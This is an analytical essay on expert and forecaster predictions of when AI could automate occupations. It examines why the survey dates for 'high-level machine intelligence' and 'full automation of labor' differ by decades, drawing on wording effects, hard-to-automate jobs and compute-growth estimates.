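LEAP's fourth wave, in late 2025, covered employment at technology companies. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, the median expert expected people with up to a year of experience to make up 7.8% of new hires at the top 15 firms in 2040. The share was 15% in 2023 and about 7% at the time of the survey. Some panellists blamed AI for the low share, and others blamed the wider economy. The forecast is about seniority and does not distinguish between occupations,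 but it suggests that the most experienced members of an occupation may be the last people working in it.

Metaculus, a public forecasting site, has forecasts for single occupations, though its users are not an expert sample and the forecasts are again about employment. In Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub*, forecasters expect large job losses over the next decade for lawyers, financial specialists, sales representatives and software developers. Although teachers' tasks overlap heavily with what language models can do, forecasters expect only a mild decline in teaching jobs because they think schools and parents will want a human in the classroom. In the first round, they expected employment to fall by 17.2% by 2035 in the occupations most exposed to AI and to grow by 4.6% in the least exposed, according to Metaculus' *Introducing the Labor Automation Forecasting Hub*.

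The forecast for software developers seems to conflict with ESPAI, whose respondents most often named computing and mathematical jobs as the last to be automated, though many of them may not have had programmers in mind. A profession can also lose many jobs long before machines can do all of its work.

### What researchers say about their own job

ESPAI respondents expected AI researchers to be automated after surgeons, but nobody asked them why. The closest evidence on the reasons comes from *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026), which reports interviews with 25 researchers, held in August and September 2025 and lasting 40 to 60 minutes each. Eleven worked or had worked at leading AI companies, nine were at universities, and the rest came from other firms and nonprofits. The interviews covered only AI research,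 and the interviewers had no prepared question about the year in which machines could take over the whole job.

Seventeen participants described a similar sequence, in which AI first speeds up programming, then handles parts of a research project under human direction, and finally runs complete research cycles alone. One company researcher said that a model which is really good at coding is "almost already very good at ML R&D", implying that little of an ML researcher's job would remain once AI had mastered coding.

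Fifteen participants distinguished generating research ideas from carrying them out, and often expected the first to be harder to automate. Some described the ability they thought AI lacked as creativity, and others as research taste.

Two participants thought the hard part was judging ideas. A machine can produce any number of them, but most research ideas are mediocre and a few are enormously valuable. A PhD student pointed out that even experts with decades of experience struggle to tell them apart. Models also tend to learn what is typical in their training data, and the valuable ideas are atypical.

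This would explain why ESPAI respondents dated the job of AI researcher so much later than the paper-writing task, which is mostly execution.

Some of the obstacles participants raised have little to do with the difficulty of the work. They mentioned limited computing power in 11 interviews and data in five. A shortage of chips could slow AI research without giving human researchers any advantage at it.

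Participants' views also differed by employer. Those at leading AI companies mostly saw a clear path to automating AI research through steady improvement. Academics more often saw major obstacles that would require new ideas, although one professor said of a PhD student's work, "I don't see any obstacle to automating them". Company researchers said they had seen earlier objections turn out to be wrong. Sceptics replied that the companies depend on investors and have reason to exaggerate.

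Field and colleagues invited 182 people and found ten of their 25 participants through professional contacts and recommendations. Because the sample was not random, the counts don't show how common each view is among AI researchers. The split between companies and universities may still matter for ESPAI. People working in industry were less likely to answer the 2023 survey. If they generally see fewer obstacles, the survey's date for automating AI researchers' work is probably somewhat later than the field as a whole would give.

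## The view that question wording produces the gap

The 69 years between the 2023 dates for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor (FAOL) may come from how the questions were asked rather than from what researchers believe about jobs. AI Impacts worded the two questions differently and led up to them differently, and any of these differences could have pushed the answers apart. On this view, a researcher who gave a date around 2047 for HLMI might well have given one around 2116 if asked about FAOL instead, while describing much the same event.

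### Why the two events should coincide

HLMI means that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. If doing a nurse's job counts as a task, then machines can do that too once HLMI arrives, and nursing is fully automatable. The same reasoning applies to every other occupation, so FAOL would have arrived as well.

Machines might be able to do every existing job and still fail at some task that no job includes, so HLMI could come after FAOL, but not before it.

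Some people prefer to think of nursing as a bundle of tasks, such as giving injections, calming frightened patients and noticing early signs of infection. Nurses also have to choose what to do next and when to drop one task for another, so a machine that can do every nursing task can do this too. A machine that could do each of the first three tasks separately but couldn't combine them might still make a poor nurse.

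The survey's designers saw the questions about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor (FAOL) as closely related. Katja Grace originally meant "task" to be general enough that a whole occupation would count as one complicated task. In the 2022 survey software, AI Impacts labelled the jobs route "HLMI via jobs", as though it were another way to ask for the HLMI date. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* describes FAOL as a "logically similar question that emphasized consequences for employment".

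Because the software assigned people at random, each group represents the whole sample. If FAOL can't come after HLMI, the FAOL group should give at least as high a probability as the HLMI group for every future year. Grace and colleagues' published forecasts show the opposite in all three waves. The table gives the wait in years from the year of each survey.

| Survey | HLMI, 10% chance | FAOL, 10% chance | HLMI, 50% chance | FAOL, 50% chance |
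|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 9 | 20 | 45 | 122 |
| 2022 | 7 | 28 | 38 | 142 |
| 2023 | 4 | 14 | 24 | 93 |

The gap in years between the forecasts for full automation of labor (FAOL) and high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is fairly small at 10% probability and very large at 50%, but the ratio of the waits is similar at both. The wait for FAOL was 2.2 to 4 times as long as the wait for HLMI at 10%, and 2.7 to 3.9 times as long at 50%.

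The 50% date for FAOL depends heavily on how the analysts fit and average the curves, steps that Adamczewski says involve judgement. But the 10% dates rely much less on extrapolation and show a proportionally similar gap, so the statistics are unlikely to have created it.

In *AI Impacts Survey*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz draws the most drastic conclusion, that the contrast between 2047 and 2116 "makes no sense". If machines could do everything better and more cheaply than people in 2047, he argues, that would include AI research, and they would then have two human generations to work on whatever jobs were left. The survey's respondents gave a median 80% chance that the pace of technology would increase dramatically within 30 years of HLMI.

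He recommends treating 2047 as roughly what researchers think. He would use 2116 only to compare it with past and future answers to the same question.

Grace and colleagues are more cautious and cannot explain the gap. They write that it would seem to be a framing effect if the two questions refer to the same event, but that respondents may also see tasks and occupations as less closely connected than the survey's designers did. Later in the paper, though, they count the gap among the survey's framing effects. They take such effects as a sign that even the average answer to any one question may be inaccurate, which casts doubt on both the earlier and the later date.

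When introducing the 2023 figures, AI Impacts wrote that the two questions "as always" produced very different answers. This pattern doesn't help settle whether the wording produces the gap, because AI Impacts has kept the wording almost the same since 2016, and an effect of wording would have come back each time.

Random assignment shows that something about the jobs route led people to give later dates, but not what, because the two routes differ in several ways and AI Impacts has not varied them one at a time. The case for each difference therefore has to rest on how it might work and how much it could plausibly explain.

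### A narrower meaning of "task"

The argument that the events coincide depends on respondents treating a whole job as a task, which many may not have done. In everyday speech, a task is usually something short with a clear end, like translating a letter or tightening a bolt. A job also includes responsibilities that nobody can write down in advance. For example, a head teacher is supposed to notice when a school is going wrong in a way no one has described before.

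Someone using the everyday meaning of "task" would read "every task" as every item on a very long list of separate assignments. Completing those would be much easier than doing every job, and a machine might manage it decades earlier.

AI researchers may be especially prone to this reading, because a task in their field is usually a defined problem on which they can score a system. AI Impacts uses the word similarly elsewhere in the questionnaire, where "AI tasks" include folding laundry and transcribing speech. The FAOL definition does refer to an occupation as a task, but only people on the jobs route read it.

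There is some evidence that respondents didn't take "every task" literally. The 2023 forecast gave HLMI an even chance within 24 years, but put solving a long-standing open problem in mathematics 27 years away. Mathematicians sometimes solve such problems, so "every task" should include them. The bar for the mathematics question was even lower in one respect, since cost did not count. The two dates are close and come from different sets of respondents, so this evidence is only suggestive.

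Respondents could also have taken "tasks" to mean mental work and "occupations" to mean both mental and physical work. The gap would then be how long they expect robotics to lag behind software. They would have to expect machines with superhuman minds to lack human dexterity for more than fifty years, which is hard to believe. This reading also fits poorly with the forecasts for single jobs, because respondents expected AI research, which is almost entirely mental, to be automated later than surgery.

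The everyday reading is more plausible, but under it the gap is not a framing effect. A framing effect is a difference caused by how a question is worded rather than what it asks about. If HLMI respondents were estimating when AI could do separate assignments and FAOL respondents were estimating when it could do whole jobs, they were answering different questions, and one person could hold both views without contradiction.

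In that case, thezvi's advice to rely on 2047 would be wrong. HLMI respondents would have been answering an easier question, so the FAOL date would be a better guide to when machines could replace people at work. Wording would still explain the gap, because a clearer definition of "task" might have closed it by moving the HLMI date later.

### The examples that come first

Respondents on the jobs route estimated dates for the four named jobs and for an occupation they wrote in themselves before they reached the question about full automation of labor (FAOL).

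Two researchers with identical opinions could give very different answers depending on which questions they see first. One starts with the HLMI question, thinks about how fast AI has moved lately, and writes 25 years for an even chance. The other works through the four jobs, names psychotherapist as a late one, and writes 80 years for it. When she gets to FAOL, she writes 80 or more, because all occupations include psychotherapy and a lower number would contradict her previous answer. The two answers differ by at least 55 years only because one researcher had to look for a hard case and the other didn't.

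Anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen or written, influences the answers in this example. So does logic, because the date for the last job sets a minimum for the date for all jobs. In 2016 the median for FAOL was within ten years of the median for the write-in occupation, so respondents did stay near their previous answer, but the published medians don't separate the two influences.

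Showing people examples can change their numerical answers. Grace and colleagues cite an extreme case from *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023), by Karger and others, in which college graduates estimated the risk of AI causing human extinction. One group first saw the odds of some rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and gave their answers as "1 in" some number. Their estimates were lower than those of other participants by a factor of nearly a million. AI Impacts warns in its *FAQ* that researchers have seen an effect of this size only once, and the answer format changed along with the examples.

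Examples do not always have a detectable effect. A 2023 question asked how much society should prioritise AI safety research, and half of the respondents saw an extra example of such research, on reducing bias in AI systems. Grace and colleagues found no significant difference between the two halves' answers (p = 0.564). However, the question had five verbal options and all respondents saw four other examples, so the extra one had much less room to change answers than an example would in a question that asks for a number of years without offering options.

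Some people also suspect that respondents gave earlier dates for HLMI because they had just considered easy examples. Someone who had just estimated when a machine could fold laundry might read "every task" as meaning similar tasks. This cannot have happened in 2022, when the questions about narrow tasks came after the HLMI question, yet the gap that year was the largest of any wave.

AI Impacts changed the order of some questions in 2023, so some people might have seen a few easy tasks before the HLMI question that year. If so, the tasks had little visible effect on the gap, since the predicted wait for FAOL was 3.7 times the wait for HLMI in 2022 and 3.9 times in 2023. Any effect of examples therefore probably comes mostly from the example jobs rather than the tasks.

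Even if question order explained the whole gap, the FAOL respondents' answer would not necessarily be worse. A forecast for everything should arguably start with the hardest part, and FAOL respondents had at least thought about a hard case. "Every task" also includes the hardest task, but nothing in the HLMI questions prompted people to think about what that might be.

This defence is limited because respondents who named a job as especially hard to automate may have focused on its difficulty and forgotten that machines able to do nearly all other work would help automate it. Their forecasts could then be too late, just as forecasts that overlook hard jobs could be too early.

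### The clause about disruption

Only HLMI respondents had to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Respondents asked about jobs could allow for a war, a pandemic or an economic collapse that would set research back, and those who did would be expected to give later dates.

Possible disruption could explain the whole gap only if respondents thought science would probably break down by 2037. The 2023 forecast for HLMI was 10% by 2027 and 50% by 2047, so a straight line between them gives roughly 30% by 2037. The forecast for FAOL by 2037 was 10%. For disruption to account for the difference, respondents must have expected a disaster to prevent about two thirds of the cases in which machines would otherwise have been ready by then.

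Other answers in the survey don't suggest that respondents thought a disaster was likely to delay AI by decades. AI Impacts reports that respondents gave a median chance of 5%, and a mean of 14.4%, that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment within 100 years. Lesser disasters are more likely, but to explain the gap they would have to delay AI by a long time. COVID-19 disrupted much of the world but did not set AI back by decades.

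Some respondents might count a political decision to halt AI development as a disruption. But that can't explain why the gap was already more than seventy years in 2016, before PauseAI began campaigning for such a halt.

The explanation also holds only if respondents were unusually careful. People on the jobs route never saw the clause, so they would have had to think of disasters unprompted. Most of them probably pictured technology developing as usual.

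The clause could still have had a slight effect, because an instruction to imagine science continuing smoothly might make people more optimistic even if they gave no thought to wars or pandemics. Nobody has measured this effect, but it seems unlikely to make a difference of more than a few years.

### Smaller differences

For respondents given fixed years, the last date was 40 years ahead for HLMI and 50 for FAOL. Some people probably spread their probabilities over whatever dates they see. Someone who always gives the last date 50% would put FAOL ten years later than HLMI, even without believing it would come later.

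But this could affect only half the sample. Respondents given fixed probabilities filled in the same three blanks for both events, and in 2023 their medians were still 50 years apart.

The difference in verbs, between machines that exist and machines that someone could build, should make the FAOL date earlier, not later.

The names of the two events may matter more. "High-level machine intelligence" suggests a property of computers, and "full automation of labor" suggests an economy without workers. Someone who skims the definition of full automation and responds to its name could easily think about employers and laws instead of what machines are able to do.

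Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) read FAOL this way in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND. They write that FAOL requires economic deployment as well as capability, although the questionnaire told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption. This is only weak evidence about how researchers read the phrase, because language models drafted most of the report and people then checked it.

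### The size of other wording effects

One wording effect in the survey is easy to measure. In 2023, 875 people answered the HLMI question by filling in years for fixed probabilities, and 837 answered by filling in probabilities for fixed years. Both groups read the same definition and the same clause about disruption. According to Grace and colleagues, the date for a 50% chance of HLMI was 17 years away for the group that filled in years and 34 years away for the group that filled in probabilities.

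Changing only the blanks and one detail of what respondents put in them moved the date by 17 years, more than the 13 years the combined forecast had moved since the 2022 survey. Sarma and colleagues put framing effects within a single definition slightly lower, at 10 to 15 years.

The main objection to wording as a full explanation is that changing the answer format moves the date by only 17 years, about a quarter of the 69-year gap. Something much stronger would be needed to produce the whole gap.

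The objection is weaker when the effects are compared as ratios. The fixed-years framing doubled the wait for HLMI, and the jobs route nearly quadrupled it. Two separate effects, each as strong as the fixed-years framing, would together quadruple the wait if they multiplied. The jobs route has at least two plausible sources of such effects, the word "occupation" and the hard examples. Whether the effects multiply is unknown, but people who are unsure whether something is 20 or 80 years away may well think more in multiples than in fixed numbers of years.

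Another wording effect in the same survey looks more like the HLMI–FAOL gap, because it also involves logically inconsistent estimates. Some respondents estimated the chance that AI advances would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. Others estimated the chance that human inability to control advanced AI would cause such an outcome. The second probability can't be higher, because loss of control is one way for AI advances to cause the outcome. Yet the mean was 16.2% for the general question and 19.4% for the specific one, and the medians were 5% and 10%.

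As thezvi points out, the doubling of the median is misleading. Hardly anyone writes 7%, so the median jumps from 5% to 10% once slightly more than half of respondents choose 10% or higher. That share was 47% for the general question and 51% for the specific one. Researchers can evidently give a narrower event a higher probability than a broader one when different people answer the two questions. But the effect was modest, since the mean rose by about a fifth, far less than a factor of four.

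### Late dates without the word "occupation"

If the word "occupation" or the list of jobs caused the whole gap, surveys without them should not show much later dates for the last tasks. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019), an earlier paper on the 2018 conference survey, provides a partial check. The survey questions it reports mentioned only tasks, yet the median wait for a 50% chance that AI could do 99% of tasks was twice the wait for 90%.

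Their survey also suggests that ESPAI's HLMI date is too early to represent what researchers think about the hardest work. In 2016, the median ESPAI respondent estimated that AI would be able to do every task in 40 years. Two years later, the median respondent in the other survey estimated 50 years for 99% of tasks, which should come sooner. The samples were different, so the ten-year gap is weak evidence. But asking about 99% of tasks draws attention to the remaining 1%, while "every" is perhaps so common a word that respondents overlook it.

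ESPAI's third method of estimating a date gives a result closer to HLMI than to FAOL. Respondents named the area of AI they had worked in longest, said how many years they had worked in it, and estimated how much of the distance to human-level performance the area had covered in that time. Grace and colleagues then assumed that progress would continue at the rate each respondent's answers implied. In 2023, the median projection was 19 years to human-level performance, compared with 24 years for HLMI and 93 for FAOL.

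The 19-year figure is for the median research area, so half of the areas would still be short of human level at that point. The figure therefore doesn't necessarily make FAOL the odd one out. Grace and colleagues say that the share of areas at human level has no clear relation to machines being able to do every task. Human-level speech recognition or image classification also doesn't amount to doing anyone's whole job. The figure fits HLMI if people take HLMI to mean that machines are about as good as humans at the problems AI researchers study, which is again the narrow reading of "task".

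Pooling the answers to both questions gives a 50% date of 2073. That would be a sensible compromise if the two questions were noisy measurements of the same event, but it isn't a forecast of either event if respondents took the questions to mean different things.

AI Impacts could test this view by changing one feature at a time in a future wave of its survey. Some respondents could get the FAOL question on the first page, with no jobs listed before it, while others could get the HLMI question after naming the hardest task they can think of. If the two dates were then similar, question order would be the main cause of the gap. If FAOL still came decades later, the gap would have to come from what people think occupations involve.

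## The view that the last occupations are much harder to automate

Researchers may date full automation of labor (FAOL) so late because they think a few jobs will remain too hard for machines for decades after the rest can be automated. On this view, work has a difficulty tail, a small set of tasks or jobs that are much harder than the others and take far longer to automate. Conference attendees surveyed by Gruetzemacher and colleagues in 2018 seem to have held a similar view, since they expected going from 90% to 99% of tasks automated to be slow.

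A tail of hard occupations can explain the gap only if some of them are hard enough to delay automation by half a century or more, and if whatever makes them hard counts more towards "every occupation" than towards "every task". There is a decent case for the first condition, but the second is much harder to defend.

### What could make a job so hard

Surgeons and electricians do skilled manual work in conditions that vary from job to job. Robots do well in factories partly because engineers arrange the factory around the robot. Engineers can't rearrange a patient's body in the same way, and an electrician in an old house has to work around whatever earlier owners left in the walls. Robots also have to be cheaper than the people they replace, and they need motors, sensors and maintenance as well as software.

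*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, 2025) shows how physical work could be automated most of a century after mental work. In its example, a machine needs ten million times as much computation to replace an hour of physical work as an hour of mental work, and the world's supply of computation grows by about 22% a year. Under these assumptions, machines can do the mental work after 11.5 years and the physical work after 92.

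The two dates are unreliable because Bara's starting supply of computation for the whole world is less than a single modern AI chip performs in a year, based on the chip speed in *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation. The lag doesn't depend on the starting supply, but it depends heavily on the growth rate. *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates that the computing power of newly sold AI chips grows by a factor of 2.5 each year. At that rate, a ten-millionfold increase takes about 18 years instead of 80. Bara also considers physical tasks that no amount of computation can automate, which people would keep doing indefinitely.

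AI research is hard to automate for a different reason, which is that feedback comes slowly. A system that writes code can test it within seconds. A researcher who chooses a year-long problem learns whether it was a good choice only at the end of the year, and sometimes not even then. Two of the researchers Field and colleagues interviewed saw judging ideas as the hard part of their job.

*What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) roughly estimates how much more computation training could need when feedback is slow. If a system has to work for a month on each training example instead of ten seconds, training takes about 100,000 times as much computation. That may overstate the problem, because skills learned on short tasks can carry over to long ones.

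Some jobs also allow very few mistakes. Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026), in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, studied 420 tasks in 263 occupations that involve interpreting what one sees. AI becomes predictably more accurate as developers spend more on data and training, but each improvement costs more than the last. If every tenfold increase in spending halved the error rate, cutting errors from 10% to 0.1% would take more than four million times the spending.

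In Li and colleagues' model, firms often do best by having AI do part of a task and paying people to do the rest, and this can remain the cheapest arrangement permanently. A job organised this way would never count as fully automatable, because the survey's definition requires machines to work unaided. But machines only have to do better than human workers, who also make mistakes. Li and colleagues also found that when a single system serves the whole economy, AI usually takes over most of any task for which firms adopt it, because the system's development cost is spread over so many users.

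Many jobs include work that nobody has written down. People often know how to do something without being able to explain it, which economists call tacit knowledge. A hospital manager is responsible for whatever goes wrong in the hospital, including problems that have never come up. A duty like that has no clear end and no agreed measure of success, so it is hard to turn into training data. Davidson cites a 2018 study by Brynjolfsson and others, which found that machine learning could do some tasks in most occupations but fully automate few occupations.

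A single job can combine several of these difficulties. A surgeon needs steady hands, must almost never make a serious mistake, and has to decide what to do when the patient's anatomy differs from the scan. Surgery can be fully automated only once machines meet all three requirements, even if they met two of them decades earlier.

### Moravec's paradox and the order of jobs

In a 1988 passage quoted in AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that computers could fairly easily match adults at checkers or intelligence tests, but that it was hard, perhaps even impossible, to make them see and move as well as a one-year-old. This mismatch between what is hard for people and what is hard for machines is known as Moravec's paradox. Moravec argued that it arises because evolution has had far longer to perfect movement and perception than abstract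 reasoning.

In *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, Erdil (2024) develops this into a forecast of which jobs AI will automate first. He estimates that a human brain performs between 10^23 and 10^25 operations by age 30. The leading AI systems of 2024 used at least that much computation and far more data, yet people were still better at many things. Erdil concludes that the brain must have better learning methods for those things.

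He then asks where evolution would have produced such methods. The human genome holds about 400 megabytes of information, while the connections in a brain would take about 100 terabytes to store, so evolution can't have encoded particular skills in the brain connection by connection. It could only improve the brain's general design and the way it learns. It would have done so most for abilities that are very old and strongly affect survival and reproduction, such as seeing, balancing and grasping. Mathematics is too recent for that, and being good at it probably had little effect on how many descendants people had.

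Erdil also explains why people misjudge which tasks are hard. They judge difficulty by how many people can do a task, so walking across a cluttered room seems easy and proving theorems seems hard. As a rough guide, he suggests comparing typical and outstanding performers who have had the same amount of training. The larger the difference between them, the sooner AI should be able to do the task.

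On this basis he expects AI to take over four kinds of work relatively early: the abstract reasoning in scientific research (including AI research), software engineering, art that needs no physical skill, and large parts of senior management. He expects car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons to come later. He doesn't put teachers and pharmacists in the late group, because his criterion is dexterity rather than whether the worker has to be present.

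ESPAI's respondents agree with Erdil that surgeons will be automated late, but they disagree about AI researchers, whom they expect to be automated even later. The occupations they named as last were most often in computing and science. If Erdil is right, most respondents correctly expect some occupations to be automated much later than the rest but are wrong about which ones.

The conflict is a little smaller than it looks, because Erdil's forecast covers the abstract reasoning in research but not necessarily the rest of a researcher's work. He also names a shortage of good training data as the one obstacle, and slow feedback is a reason to expect one. But he thinks developers can overcome the shortage by paying people to produce data and having AI generate more.

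Schaal (2025), in *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, applied Erdil's argument to the whole US labor market. Three language models rated more than 19,000 O*NET tasks on four features:

- how much people differ in how well they do the task
- how much training data exists
- how much tacit knowledge the task needs
- whether the human brain has a natural advantage at it

Schaal averaged the ratings into a score for each occupation, counting its core tasks twice. Management, science and other technical jobs came out as the easiest to automate, and maintenance, agriculture and construction as the hardest. The lowest-scoring occupations included riggers, power-line installers and quarry rock splitters.

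This shows what Erdil's theory implies for each job but doesn't test it, because the models rated the same features that the theory treats as important. The instructions to the models also gave debugging software as an example of a task with plenty of data, which may have raised the scores of software jobs. Tacit knowledge did not fit the pattern of the other features, since better-paid workers tended to have more of it even though their jobs scored as easier to automate overall. Schaal gave all four features equal weight, so if tacit knowledge matters much more than the others, research and management could still be automated late.

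Rankings of this kind have also changed a lot. Schaal's scores are negatively correlated with those of Frey and Osborne, whose 2013 forecast relied on what computers could not yet do. Epoch AI's *What AI can currently do is not the story* argues that later developments overturned that forecast, and that reasoning from first principles, as Erdil does, is better.

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan rejects the paradox. According to the Berkman Klein Center (2026), where he is a faculty associate, he thinks it reflects technologists' values more than facts. There is some reason to doubt the paradox, since people have little cause to remark on tasks that are easy for both humans and machines, or hard for both. The mismatches may be famous only because they stand out, even if they aren't typical.

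Some occupations may still be much harder to automate than the rest. But the best-known theory of what machines find hard does not support the late date that surveyed experts give for automating AI researchers, so the argument for that date has to rest on slow feedback and tacit knowledge.

### The last of many jobs

Even if no single job is especially hard, the last of many jobs can come very late. Suppose that each of n jobs has a 50% chance of becoming automatable within 30 years, that its chance is the same in every year until it happens, and that progress on one job says nothing about progress on another. The chance that a given job is still not automatable after t years is 2^(−t/30), which is one half after 30 years and one quarter after 60. The chance that all n jobs are automatable by then is

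(1 − 2^(−t/30))^n.

For four jobs, this is only one in 16 after 30 years. Setting the expression equal to one half gives the median wait for the last job:

t = −30 × log₂(1 − 2^(−1/n)).

The wait is about 80 years for four jobs and 215 years for a hundred. Every further tenfold increase in the number of jobs adds about a century.

If a job has a constant chance of being automated each year, the range of possible dates is very wide, with a one in ten chance that automation takes more than 100 years. Respondents in 2016 were more confident than that about surgery, with median answers of 10 years for a 10% chance of automation, 30 years for 50% and 50 years for 90%. A bell curve fits all three points, and it implies that the last job will be automated much sooner than a constant yearly chance does. The table compares the two assumptions, using O*NET's roughly 900 occupations and 19,000 tasks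 for the last two rows.

| Number of independent jobs or tasks | Median wait for the last, constant chance per year | Median wait for the last, bell curve from the surgeon answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 years | 30 years |
| 4 | 80 years | 46 years |
| 100 | 215 years | 68 years |
| 900 | 310 years | 79 years |
| 19,000 | 442 years | 92 years |

The assumption that the jobs are independent matters even more than the shape of the curve. If the jobs were perfectly correlated, they would all become automatable in the same year, and the median would stay at 30 years however many there were. The true correlation must be somewhere between none and perfect, because a general-purpose system that plans and reasons better would help with many jobs at once, while better robot hands would help more with surgery than with accounting.

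So a forecaster who thinks the automation of surgery is about 30 years away, and that no other job is harder to automate, can still reasonably put the full automation of labor (FAOL) 60 or 70 years away.

However, the same reasoning applies to "every task", the standard for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). O*NET lists about twenty times as many tasks as occupations, so the last task should take longer to automate than the last occupation, as it does in the table. Even if the dates are correlated, the last occupation can't come after the last task, assuming machines can do an occupation once they can do all its tasks. A tail should therefore have delayed HLMI at least as much as FAOL, but respondents put HLMI 69 years earlier.

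A tail alone can't explain the gap. Perhaps both groups believed in a tail, but only those who had just named a hard job thought of it. Or perhaps respondents took "task" to mean a short, well-defined assignment, and so counted tacit knowledge and open-ended duties as part of an occupation but not as tasks. Dexterity, reliability and slow feedback explain the difference between answers to the two questions much less well, because wiring a house and performing surgery are tasks in almost any sense of the word.

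### Whether AI fails at the harder tasks

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) gives some direct evidence on tails in text-based work. The MIT researchers prepared 12,078 realistic examples of 6,648 O*NET tasks and gave each example to five of 41 language models. People with experience in the job then rated the answers from 1 to 9. A score of 7 or more meant that a manager would accept the work without edits.

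The study measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person. If AI's success rate drops steeply as tasks get longer, AI fails at nearly all long tasks until some improvement suddenly lets it do them. Mertens and colleagues call this pattern a crashing wave. If the success rate drops only slightly, AI gets better at short and long tasks together, like a rising tide.

Mertens and colleagues found that success rates fall only slightly as tasks get longer. In their fitted curve, the log-odds of success, ln(p/(1 − p)), fall by 0.27 for each tenfold increase in duration. A model that succeeds at 60% of tasks of one length would therefore succeed at about 53% of tasks ten times as long. On this curve, the best models of mid-2024 succeeded at 67% of tasks that take people about six minutes and 44% of those that take about five days. Kwa and others (2025), at the evaluation group METR, had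 found a steeper slope of −1.08 on research and software tasks, which would lower a 60% success rate to about 34% for tasks ten times as long.

Mertens and colleagues tested several explanations for why their slope is flatter than METR's. Leaving out METR's shortest tasks hardly changed METR's slope. Errors in the reported task durations could make their own slope look too flat, but the typical estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5 to explain the whole difference. They think the kind of task matters more, because METR's tasks tend to have definite right answers, while ordinary office work often has many acceptable ones.

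Newer models improved by similar amounts on tasks of all lengths. On tasks that take people an hour and a half, the success rate of the best models rose from 60% to more than 70% between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025. The failure rate halved every 2.2 to 2.8 years. If the trend continues, the models will have success rates of 88% to 97% on most tasks in the study by 2030.

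This trend gives a rough idea of how much delay a need for high reliability could add. If the failure rate keeps halving at the same pace, cutting it from 10% to 0.1% will take 15 to 19 years, which is only about a quarter of the gap between HLMI and FAOL.

It also suggests how much later whole jobs might be automated than their individual tasks. Li and colleagues count an average of 18.5 O*NET tasks per occupation. If failures are independent, a model that succeeds 97% of the time at each of 18 tasks would complete all 18 only 58% of the time. To complete the whole set 97% of the time, it would have to cut its failure rate on each task from 3% to about 0.17%, which would take another nine to twelve years at the same pace. So even if "every task" is read narrowly, as doing each task well on its own, this calculation gives a lag of roughly a decade rather than seven years.

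The results by type of job slightly support the respondents' choice of late occupations. Models produced acceptable work for about 55% or 56% of tasks in computing, science and management, three of the five job families that respondents most often named as last, compared with 69% in installation, maintenance and repair. But the tasks in those three families also took people much longer, and a gap of 13 or 14 percentage points is too small to suggest that the jobs are much harder to automate.

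The figure for repair work also shows the study's main limitation, because it covers the written part of a mechanic's job, such as reports and instructions, and leaves out the repairs. Mertens and colleagues included only tasks for which GPT-4 judged that a language model could save at least 10% of the time. They also gave the models all the information they needed in advance, which excludes work that depends on repeated dealings with other people. A tail of much harder tasks is most likely in the work that the study left out. The study does show that ordinary written work has no obvious tail, at least for tasks that take up to about a week.

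### The gap measured in computation

Much of AI's progress has come from training systems with more computation and using that computation more efficiently. Researchers combine the two in a measure called effective compute. If a better training method gives the same result with half the computation, effective compute doubles without any new hardware. Researchers can express how much harder the last tasks are to automate by how much more effective compute they need.

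Davidson estimates the gap between AI that could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and AI that could readily do all of them. "Readily" means that organisations could profitably adapt the AI and their own work within a year. His best guess is that the second system needs 10,000 times as much effective compute to train, but he considers anything from 10 times to 100 million times plausible.

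The evidence for this estimate is indirect and inconsistent. GPT-3 took about 300 times as much computation to train as GPT-2, and Davidson guesses that two more jumps of that size, or about five orders of magnitude, might close the gap. Comparing brain size with intelligence in humans and chimpanzees suggests a gap of only one or two orders of magnitude. If the last tasks require training with very slow feedback, the gap is more than five.

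He then estimates how long it would take to cross the gap. If effective compute grows by about half an order of magnitude a year, crossing four orders of magnitude would take eight years. When he accounts for partly capable AI speeding up AI research, his best guess falls to about five years. He also ran 10,000 simulations with different assumptions. Among those that reached full automation by 2100, the median time was about three years, and 1% took more than 28 years.

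A delay of 69 years is very unlikely in those simulations, but Davidson's gap differs from the survey's. His starts when AI can do 20% of tasks, whereas the survey's starts when AI can do all of them. His also covers only the mental side of work, which includes a plumber's ability to make sense of what he sees but not a machine that can turn the wrench.

*GATE* adopts Davidson's idea and adds a specific curve. Once effective compute passes a threshold, each tenfold increase automates the same additional share of tasks until all are automated. The last tenth of tasks is therefore no harder to reach than any other tenth. The model assumes there is no final group of much harder tasks, which would flatten the curve near the top. It also ignores the difference between mental and manual work, as its developers acknowledge.

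Multiplying the 69-year gap by the annual growth of effective compute converts it into the same unit. According to Epoch AI, the computation used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, or by 0.7 orders of magnitude a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold a year for software efficiency, which adds another order of magnitude. The total is 1.7 orders of magnitude a year, or about 117 over 69 years.

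The answer depends heavily on the growth rate. *Takeoff speeds update crunch time*, which updates Davidson's model, uses a growth rate of about 12x a year instead of the original 2.5x.

| Source of the growth rate | Growth per year | Orders of magnitude over 69 years |
|---|---|---|
| Bara's example (computation only) | 1.22 times | 6 |
| Davidson's original model | 2.5 times | 27 |
| Updated version of Davidson's model | 12 times | 74 |
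| Epoch AI's current estimates | 50 times | 117 |

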